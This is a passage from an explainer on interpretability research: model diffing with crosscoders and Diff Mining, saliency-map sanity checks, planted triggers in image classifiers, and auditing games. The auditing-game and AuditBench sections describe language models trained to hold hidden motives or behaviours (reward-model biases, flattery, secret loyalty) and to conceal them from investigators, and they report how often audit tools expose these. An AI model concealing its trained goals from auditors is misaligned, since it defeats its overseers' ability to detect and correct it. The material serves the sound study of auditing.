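| Feature | Standard | 1% reserved | 3% reserved | 5% reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party alignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 runs |
| American exceptionalism | No | Yes | Yes | 2 of 3 runs |
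| Chinese lending | No | No | Yes | 2 of 3 runs |
| Taiwan | No | No | No | 2 of 3 runs |
| Hong Kong | No | No | No | 2 of 3 runs |

In the standard crosscoder, the Communist Party feature ranked 1,898th by relative norm, so an engineer who inspected the top thousand features would have missed it. Failing to find a feature in a single run is therefore weak evidence that the models don't differ.

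### Data, post-training or architecture

The models differ in pretraining data, post-training (the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant) and architecture. Jiralerspong and Bricken don't say which of these differences produced the features, but there are clues in some of the outputs.

Post-training is the most likely source of the copyright feature. When asked for lyrics, GPT-OSS writes in its reasoning that they are copyrighted and that policy requires a refusal. A model is more likely to learn this from examples of how an assistant should behave than from ordinary web pages.

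The origin of the Communist Party feature is less clear. Qwen's refusal to discuss 1989 is worded like an assistant's, which suggests that the feature came from post-training. But strongly steering the Hong Kong feature made Qwen switch to Chinese and write what reads like an official statement, a style it could have learned from pretraining data.

The DeepSeek result doesn't settle the question, because that model is built on Qwen3-8B and has the same architecture and much of the same training history. A feature present in both could come from their shared pretraining or from separate post-training by two Chinese companies. Researchers could look for the feature in the version of Qwen3-8B without post-training. If steering it there produced the same official phrasing, pretraining would be enough to explain the feature.

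For American exceptionalism, English-language web text is a plausible source, but no experiment separates it from Meta's post-training.

Architecture is unlikely to cause political opinions, but it could affect how a model represents a concept, as could the random weights from which training starts. This might explain why both models had their own features for hacking or violence. A useful control would be to train a DFC on two models with the same architecture and training data but different initial weights. Features reserved for either model would then reflect chance or errors in the method, and counting them would indicate how many such features to expect when comparing Llama with Qwen.

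### Comparing the answers directly

Anyone who asked both models about 1989 could notice Qwen's refusal without a crosscoder. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tests how much researchers can learn from models' answers alone. It compares two ways of finding patterns in the answers each pair of models gave to 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations.

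In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. A program groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives shorter answers". In the other method, a separate model with an SAE reads all the answers, and a program looks for SAE features that are active more often for one model's answers. This SAE shows how that separate model represents the text, not what happens inside the models that wrote it, so the study didn't test crosscoders directly.

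A judge model checked each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge finds the behaviour and can attribute it to one of the answers. Accuracy is the share of those cases in which it attributes the behaviour to the model that the hypothesis names. An earlier way of combining them was equivalent to

score = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model gets the same score, 0.1, as one that appears on every prompt but identifies the right model only 55% of the time. Kempf and colleagues therefore reported frequency and accuracy separately. They also had three language models rate how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis was, and measured the acceptance rate, the share of hypotheses that the judge confirmed on the original 1,000 prompts.

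They made three comparisons: a Qwen model before and after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, a Gemma model before and after fine-tuning to assume that the user is a woman, and two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The table gives some of the results for Qwen and Gemini.

| Hypothesis | Method | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen gives unethical or dangerous advice | Language model | 100.0% | 3.4% |
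| Fine-tuned Qwen gives counter-intuitive or harmful advice, often overconfidently | SAE | 96.5% | 17.2% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen gives much shorter answers | Language model | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Newer Gemini organises information in tables | Language model | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| Newer Gemini uses table symbols | SAE | 95.7% | 9.2% |

Overall, the methods had similar accuracy, frequency and interest ratings. The language model's hypotheses were consistently more abstract, averaging 4.17 out of 5 for Gemma against 2.71 for the SAE method, and the judge usually accepted more of them. Only the language model detected that fine-tuning had cut Qwen's average answer from 496 tokens to 68 and that Qwen had begun to invent facts.

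The SAE method was better at spotting small details. It explicitly detected that the newer Gemini used more mathematical notation, and its hypotheses about Gemini were more accurate on average (72.3% against 63.4%). Simple text searches confirmed that the share of answers containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share containing equations from 5.2% to 11.1%.

Neither method found the assumption that the user was a woman. The fine-tuning had worked, because the model made this assumption when asked, for example, what to wear to a wedding. But another language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 prompts as likely to bring it out. Even when the researchers sampled 200 answers to each of these from both Gemma models, fewer than 7% assumed a female user, and the models did not differ significantly. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same result.

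The methods failed because the difference hardly appeared in the text. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it, but they did not test this. More prompts about clothing or dating might also have worked, although an engineer would need a reason to choose them.

### Comparing next-token scores

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score before it chooses the next one, so a change can affect the scores without affecting the answer. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, used these scores to find out what a model had learned in fine-tuning. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on documents about cakes, and both versions then read "The weather today is":

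```
next token    base model    fine-tuned    difference
sunny             9.0           9.1          +0.1
cold              8.0           7.9          -0.1
cake             -2.0           1.0          +3.0
```

"Cake" has by far the largest increase, but if these were the only options, the fine-tuned model would output it only about once in 4,000 attempts, so a reader would probably never see it.

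Diff Mining repeats this comparison at the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web texts, or 30,000 positions in total. At each position, it records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then ranks tokens by how often they appear in these lists. In one model trained on false facts about baking, the score for "cake" rose at 29,862 positions.

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic leaves unusually clear traces, so Kocher and colleagues made the topic harder to detect by mixing in up to twice as much ordinary text. At every mixture, Diff Mining, which uses the models' output scores, found a larger share of relevant tokens than Activation Difference Lens, which averages the differences between the two models' internal activations. An AI agent trying to identify the topic also did better with Diff Mining's list.

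Diff Mining also worked on models trained to hide something. One model had learned never to say the word "smile" in a guessing game, and Diff Mining's list of tokens for it included "selfies", "emojis" and "photographs". A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained on 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, then trained to conceal them. The list contained tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched the belief that recipes score higher if they include chocolate, and "Kotlin" matched a belief about that programming language.

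The results depended on the text used. Colour words appeared with multilingual text, which matched a belief about Spanish answers, and "odds" appeared with maths problems, which matched a belief about probabilities.

These matches are easier to recognise with the list of 52 beliefs. An engineer who sees only "chocolate" knows which topic to investigate but not the specific belief. Some tokens instead reflect how the training documents were written. When the researchers grouped the tokens for a model trained on both cakes and computer code, one group was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic training documents.

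Diff Mining needs the original model, a shared tokenizer and the scores of many possible tokens, which companies often don't provide for closed models. Llama and Qwen use different tokenizers, so Diff Mining can't compare them in its current form, although Kocher and colleagues suggest adapting Jiralerspong and Bricken's method for matching tokens.

### What internal features add

The clearest advantage of an internal feature is that an engineer can change it and see what happens. Comparing answers may show that GPT-OSS refuses to reproduce lyrics and that Qwen avoids several Chinese political topics. Steering also showed that a single direction in GPT-OSS can switch copyright refusals on and off, and that one direction in Qwen affects answers about 1989, Hong Kong and Xinjiang. This suggests that Qwen's answers on these topics share an internal cause, so an engineer might be able to correct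 them together. However, GPT-OSS lost coherence when steered, so such an edit is not yet a safe repair.

Internal features may also help researchers discover differences between models, because a crosscoder can find a feature when the models only process text about a topic. Jiralerspong and Bricken found the copyright feature in general web text and conversations, without writing prompts about copyright. But GPT-OSS gives the reason in its refusals, so comparing the models' answers could also have revealed the behaviour if enough of the prompts had asked for lyrics or book passages.

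The crosscoder also takes more compute. For each pair of models, the researchers used three H100 processors for about a day to collect activations and another for a day of training, then sent about 500,000 queries to Claude to label the features. To show that the crosscoder finds differences that less compute-intensive methods miss, researchers would need to run both on the same models. The Gemma model that assumes its user is a woman would be a good test case, because its creators know what they trained it to do and comparing its answers has already failed.

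## Do visualizations reveal planted faults?

Researchers usually publish a visualization when it helped them find something. They have less reason to publish cases where they studied a set of maps and found nothing, or suspected a cue that turned out to be harmless. Published successes therefore can't show how often a method works. To measure that, researchers plant a fault in a model and test whether the method exposes it.

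The hit rate is the share of faulty models that a method's user flags as faulty, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound models that the user wrongly flags. Suppose an engineer examines attribution maps from ten cow classifiers that rely on grass and ten that don't, and flags eight of the first group and six of the second. The hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 60%. The hit rate is not enough on its own, because flagging all 20 models would have raised it to 100%. False alarms matter even more when faults are rare. If 10 of 100 models relied on grass, the same two rates would produce 8 correct flags and 54 false ones.

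### Attribution maps of a network with random weights

An attribution map can help debug a model only if it depends on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a network's weights with random values, layer by layer, starting at the output. Randomizing every layer erased everything the network had learned, so its maps should have looked completely different.

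Gradient maps, the most basic kind, changed substantially. So did the maps from Grad-CAM, which adds up the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their effect on the class score. Maps from guided backpropagation, a method derived from the deconvnet, barely changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using a trained model.

Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, which can make a random network's map look convincing. Consider four pixels, two from a black background and two from a white digit:

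```
                     background      digit
pixel values          0     0      5     5
trained gradients     2    -1      3    -1
product               0     0     15    -5
random gradients     -1     2     -2     1
product               0     0    -10     5
```

The random weights reverse the signs, but both maps are blank on the background and strong on the digit. If the engineer displays only the size of each value, the two maps look alike. Similarly, in the experiments, the rank correlation between the old and new signed maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several more steps.

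The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned its shape.

### Which bugs the maps expose

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted several kinds of bug and compared 15 attribution methods. To create a spurious cue, they placed every bird in the training images against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network then classified 97% of empty backgrounds as the matching animal, which confirmed that it had learned the cue.

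Each map's score was its structural similarity to a mask, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a lenient target, a background mask weighted by each method's own map of the empty background. Against a plain mask, which gives full credit for the background and none for the animal, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1. Most of the maps put weight on the planted cue.

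The maps were much less useful for other bugs:

- **Wrong labels.** The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels. For a given image, the map from a network trained on the wrong label had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99 to the map from a network trained on the right one.
- **Lost weights.** Guided backpropagation, the deconvnet and some variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did not respond when the later layers lost their learned weights. LRP was also the method that exposed the horse classifier's source tag, so cutting out and pasting in the tag was an essential check there.
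- **Unfamiliar images.** Gradient maps of clothing pictures looked moderately similar (0.57) whether the network had learned from clothing or from ImageNet, although the two maps ranked the pixels in unrelated orders.

In one study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, predictions and attribution maps, and rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound model and 2 or 3 for one that relied on backgrounds, depending on the attribution method. Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1 or 2, but mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. People who can't judge the predictions themselves, as with most medical images, couldn't rely on this.

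### Looking for an unknown cue

The background was in every picture, so those participants did not have to guess where a cue might be. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case of an engineer who doesn't know what to look for. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as clean if none of the cues moved more than 10%.

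The table gives the similarity scores for the tag in hand X-rays, where the task was to estimate a child's stage of development.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's map of a tagged image, with the tag's true area | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean model's map of a tagged image, with the tag's true area | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
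| Faulty and clean models' maps of an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The faulty model's maps highlighted the tag, but the clean model's maps highlighted it nearly as much. In the dog photographs, the gradient map matched the tag slightly better for the clean model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). An engineer who treated a highlighted tag as evidence of a fault would raise many false alarms.

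The last row shows what an engineer with only untagged images would see. The two models' maps look much the same with guided backpropagation and differ more with the other methods. But an untagged image contains nothing that could reveal the tag, and the engineer rarely has a clean copy of the model for comparison. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even on blurred images.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. They told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible spurious cues. They tested three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image. TCAV measures how much a concept chosen in advance, such as a tag, affects a class. Influence functions find the training images that most affected a prediction. The table gives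 the median ratings.

| Explanation | Clean model, not told | Clean model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who used TCAV and knew about the possible cues rejected the faulty model. The others weren't entirely misled, since SmoothGrad users rated the faulty model one point below the clean one. But a median rating of 3 would not stop a hospital from using the model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective for unknown cues.

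### Heatmaps as input to another program

In *ViG-Bias*, Marani, Hanini and colleagues (2024) found that heatmaps highlight spurious cues. One of their tests used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which most people with blond hair are women, so a classifier trained to recognise blond hair can use the face as a cue. The researchers outlined the hair and the face in each picture and measured how much each area overlapped with the brightest part of a Grad-CAM map. In the pictures where the cue conflicted with the label, the brightest part overlapped significantly more with the face than with the hair.

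They then used the maps to improve three existing programs that search for groups of images on which a classifier performs badly. They hid everything outside the highlighted area of each image before a program processed it. The table shows the share of the ten top-ranked images in a discovered group that belonged to the true group, without and with the maps. In Waterbirds, the cue is the land or water behind a bird. NICO++ is a harder collection with several cues, and the table gives results for its middle version.

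| Program | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOMINO | 90% → 92% | 87% → 90% | 24% → 24% |
| Bias-to-Text | 92% → 97% | 64% → 70% | – |
| FACTS | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 60.8% → 66.7% |

These results are compatible with those of Adebayo and colleagues. The programs were given labelled images that contained the cue and used the classifier's mistakes to group images, so they needed the maps only to narrow the search. In the user study, people had to notice the cue themselves and decide whether it mattered. The two studies also agree on a limit, as Marani and colleagues expect their method to miss cues that affect the whole image, such as noise from a particular scanner. Their overlap test doesn't give a false-alarm rate either, which would require maps from a classifier that recognises hair without using the face.

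### Recognising triggers in synthesised images

Attribution maps need an image that contains the cue, whereas synthesised images could in principle reveal a cue that no available photograph shows. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested this with 12 triggers, each of which makes a ResNet-50 give a particular wrong answer. There were four of each kind:

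| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley face pasted into the image gives "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| Style | An image redrawn in the style of a jaguar picture gives "vizsla", a dog breed | 82% to 100% |
| Natural object | A photograph that contains a fork gives "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a standard test would hardly have exposed the triggers.

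The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained a patch. Most of the methods struggled to outperform an edge detector at locating it.

They then used nine methods to synthesise or select images for each trigger. They showed 1,000 people ten images per trigger and asked them to choose the trigger from eight options. Each method had its own group of 100 people, and a tenth group of 100 saw images from all nine methods combined. People would be right 12.5% of the time by guessing, and were right 49% of the time with the best method, according to Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*.

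The methods fell into rough groups:

- **Worst:** TABOR, a trigger-detection program, and the two versions of feature visualization that build an image from wave patterns.
- **Best:** feature visualization of the class score with a small network drawing the image, two methods that use an image generator to make patches, and SNAFUE, which looks for natural images that resemble such patches.
- **All nine together:** slightly better than any single method, though the difference was not statistically significant.

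A feature visualization that maximises the "bullfrog" score may simply show a bullfrog, because the network learned far more from real bullfrogs than from smiley faces. Patch methods are more relevant because they look for what would make the network classify a picture of something else as a bullfrog. Visualizing individual units inside the network helped even less than visualizing the class score, probably because many units together represent a trigger and most of the displayed units had little to do with it.

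None of the methods helped people find the style triggers, perhaps partly because a style is hard to recognise from a few distorted pictures.

The organisers of the 2024 competition challenged researchers to beat the 49% and to find four secret natural-object triggers. One team set a new record by fine-tuning an image generator to make patches that fool the network without resembling the target class. That team also identified all four triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant). TextCAVs also identified all four, by listing the words that affect a class more strongly in the altered network than in an ordinary one. Two other entries found three triggers each, and another found one. The style triggers remained difficult.

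These tests were easier than ordinary debugging. The methods started from the class the trigger produced, the survey included the right answer among its options, and TextCAVs could use a clean network for comparison. Casper and colleagues add that planted triggers tend to create unusually strong associations. The survey didn't include classes without a trigger, so it couldn't measure how often people would see a trigger that wasn't there.

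### When to trust a synthesised image

A synthesised image may activate a unit by a different route from the one photographs take. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) checked this in Inception-V1, an image classifier. They generated an image for each class and compared the activations it produced, layer by layer, with those produced by photographs of the class. They put the result on a scale where 0 is the usual similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the usual similarity between photographs of the same class:

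score = (s_image − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

If photographs of cats have a similarity of 0.5 to each other and 0.2 to photographs of other things, a synthesised cat with a similarity of 0.23 to cat photographs scores 0.1. The actual scores were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, where a synthesised cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. The scores rose only in the last third.

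This is why such a picture can suggest the right object but be a poor guide to how the network recognises it. The test covered one visualization method and one network's class scores, so other methods need separate tests.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing a unit's strongest and weakest inputs doesn't guarantee a correct prediction of its response to any other input. If one image gives a unit its maximum activation of 1 and another gives its minimum of 0, a photograph of a cat could still produce 0.1 or 0.9. The proof covers neural networks in general and even some much simpler functions. Because it concerns the worst case, it shows that a picture by itself can't rule out a wrong prediction, but not that most pictures mislead.

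Someone can also build a network that classifies photographs normally but produces misleading feature visualizations, so outside auditors shouldn't rely on these pictures alone. The researchers recommend using visualizations to explore ideas rather than confirm them, and combining the pictures with real examples.

### A hidden motive in a language model

The equivalent test for language models is an auditing game, in which an investigator tries to discover a behaviour that researchers have trained into a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe a model's activations in words.

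The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had first trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One was a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes, which also appeared in the Diff Mining test. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why it did so.

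The investigator, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could prompt the model and, depending on the run, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a search of the training data. It succeeded if its report established that the model had encoded information about the biases as a documented phenomenon, and finding chocolate in the recipes was not enough to show this.

According to Anthropic's summary, when the agent had no access to the training data, it won in 12% to 15% of runs with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools. When it won, it typically got the model to show an odd habit and then found a description of the habit as a known reward-model bias. These descriptions appeared most often at the token that marks the start of the model's answer.

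SAEs did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. An earlier study had succeeded with an SAE trained on the invented documents, whereas here both the SAEs and the NLA were trained on general data. The comparison still favours the NLA somewhat, because it started as a copy of the target model and so already contained traces of that model's training data.

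Searching the training data changed the result:

- **All training data available:** The NLA improved the agent's win rate, and the SAE did not.
- **Only the pretraining data available:** Searching was effective by itself and the NLA added nothing. The agent often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately.

Surprisingly, the agent did better with only the pretraining data than with everything. When it had the later training data, it tended to look there first, presumably because it expected the fault to come from that stage.

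NLAs did not help the agent find significantly more of the individual habits. The layer also mattered, since an NLA trained on a later layer described specific biases but never mentioned reward models.

At a win rate of 12% to 15%, most audits still failed. If runs were independent, ten runs at 13% would have about a 75% chance of at least one win. But the engineer would have ten reports, probably with several different explanations, and would need another way to tell which was right. Running the same agent on an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would show how often the agent reports a hidden motive that doesn't exist.

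### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Results from one model may depend on its particular fault, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour in two ways, through documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They also trained the models not to confess, using two methods.

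An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent identified the behaviour.

| Tools | Success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and continuations of plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat and simulated user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and answers with a prescribed opening | 51.6% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
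| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the second to fourth rows, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

The tools that read or change activations performed worse overall than the best prompting tools. They helped most on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker protection against confessing, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. SAEs helped little on any kind of model. Activation oracles, which give written answers to questions about activations, were among the better of these tools and beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

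A tool could reveal useful evidence without helping the agent. In some cases, the agent rarely used the tool, couldn't tell the evidence from noise, or didn't use it to form a hypothesis. A more capable agent might therefore learn more from the same displays.

The scoring was generous. The agent made ten guesses per run, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted the run as a success if any guess was right. Nine wrong guesses did not lower the score, although an engineer would have to investigate each one.

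*Pando* (2026) uses simpler faults so that researchers can check a tool's output in more detail. Each model learns a yes-or-no rule about records with ten named fields, such as approving a loan if income is high and debt is low. An agent sees ten of the model's decisions, with or without a tool's output for those records, and predicts the model's decisions on new records. Because the researchers know the rule, they can tell whether a tool highlights the fields the rule uses or any field in the record. The paper argues that its negative results are informative because tools that struggle with such simple rules are unlikely to succeed in real audits.

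### Planted and natural faults

How researchers plant a fault can affect how easy it is to find. In AuditBench, having the model continue plain text exposed the planted behaviour in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, but brought only modest gains on models trained on conversations. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also found that interpretability results for models with planted faults depend strongly on the training method. The 12% to 15% in Anthropic's test might therefore have been quite different if the model had learned its motive only from examples of behaviour.

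Planting a fault may damage the model in other ways. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking that the altered model shows the intended behaviour reliably and is as capable as the original. It lists the study that created Anthropic's test model as measuring the planted behaviour, but not the model's general chat ability or how natural its activations are. If the training leaves unusual activations, a tool may detect those and miss the same behaviour in a model that developed it naturally.

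*Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether a tool's advantage on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. It uses counterfactual experiments, which change the input and check how the model's answer changes. Researchers can run these experiments on any behaviour, planted or natural.
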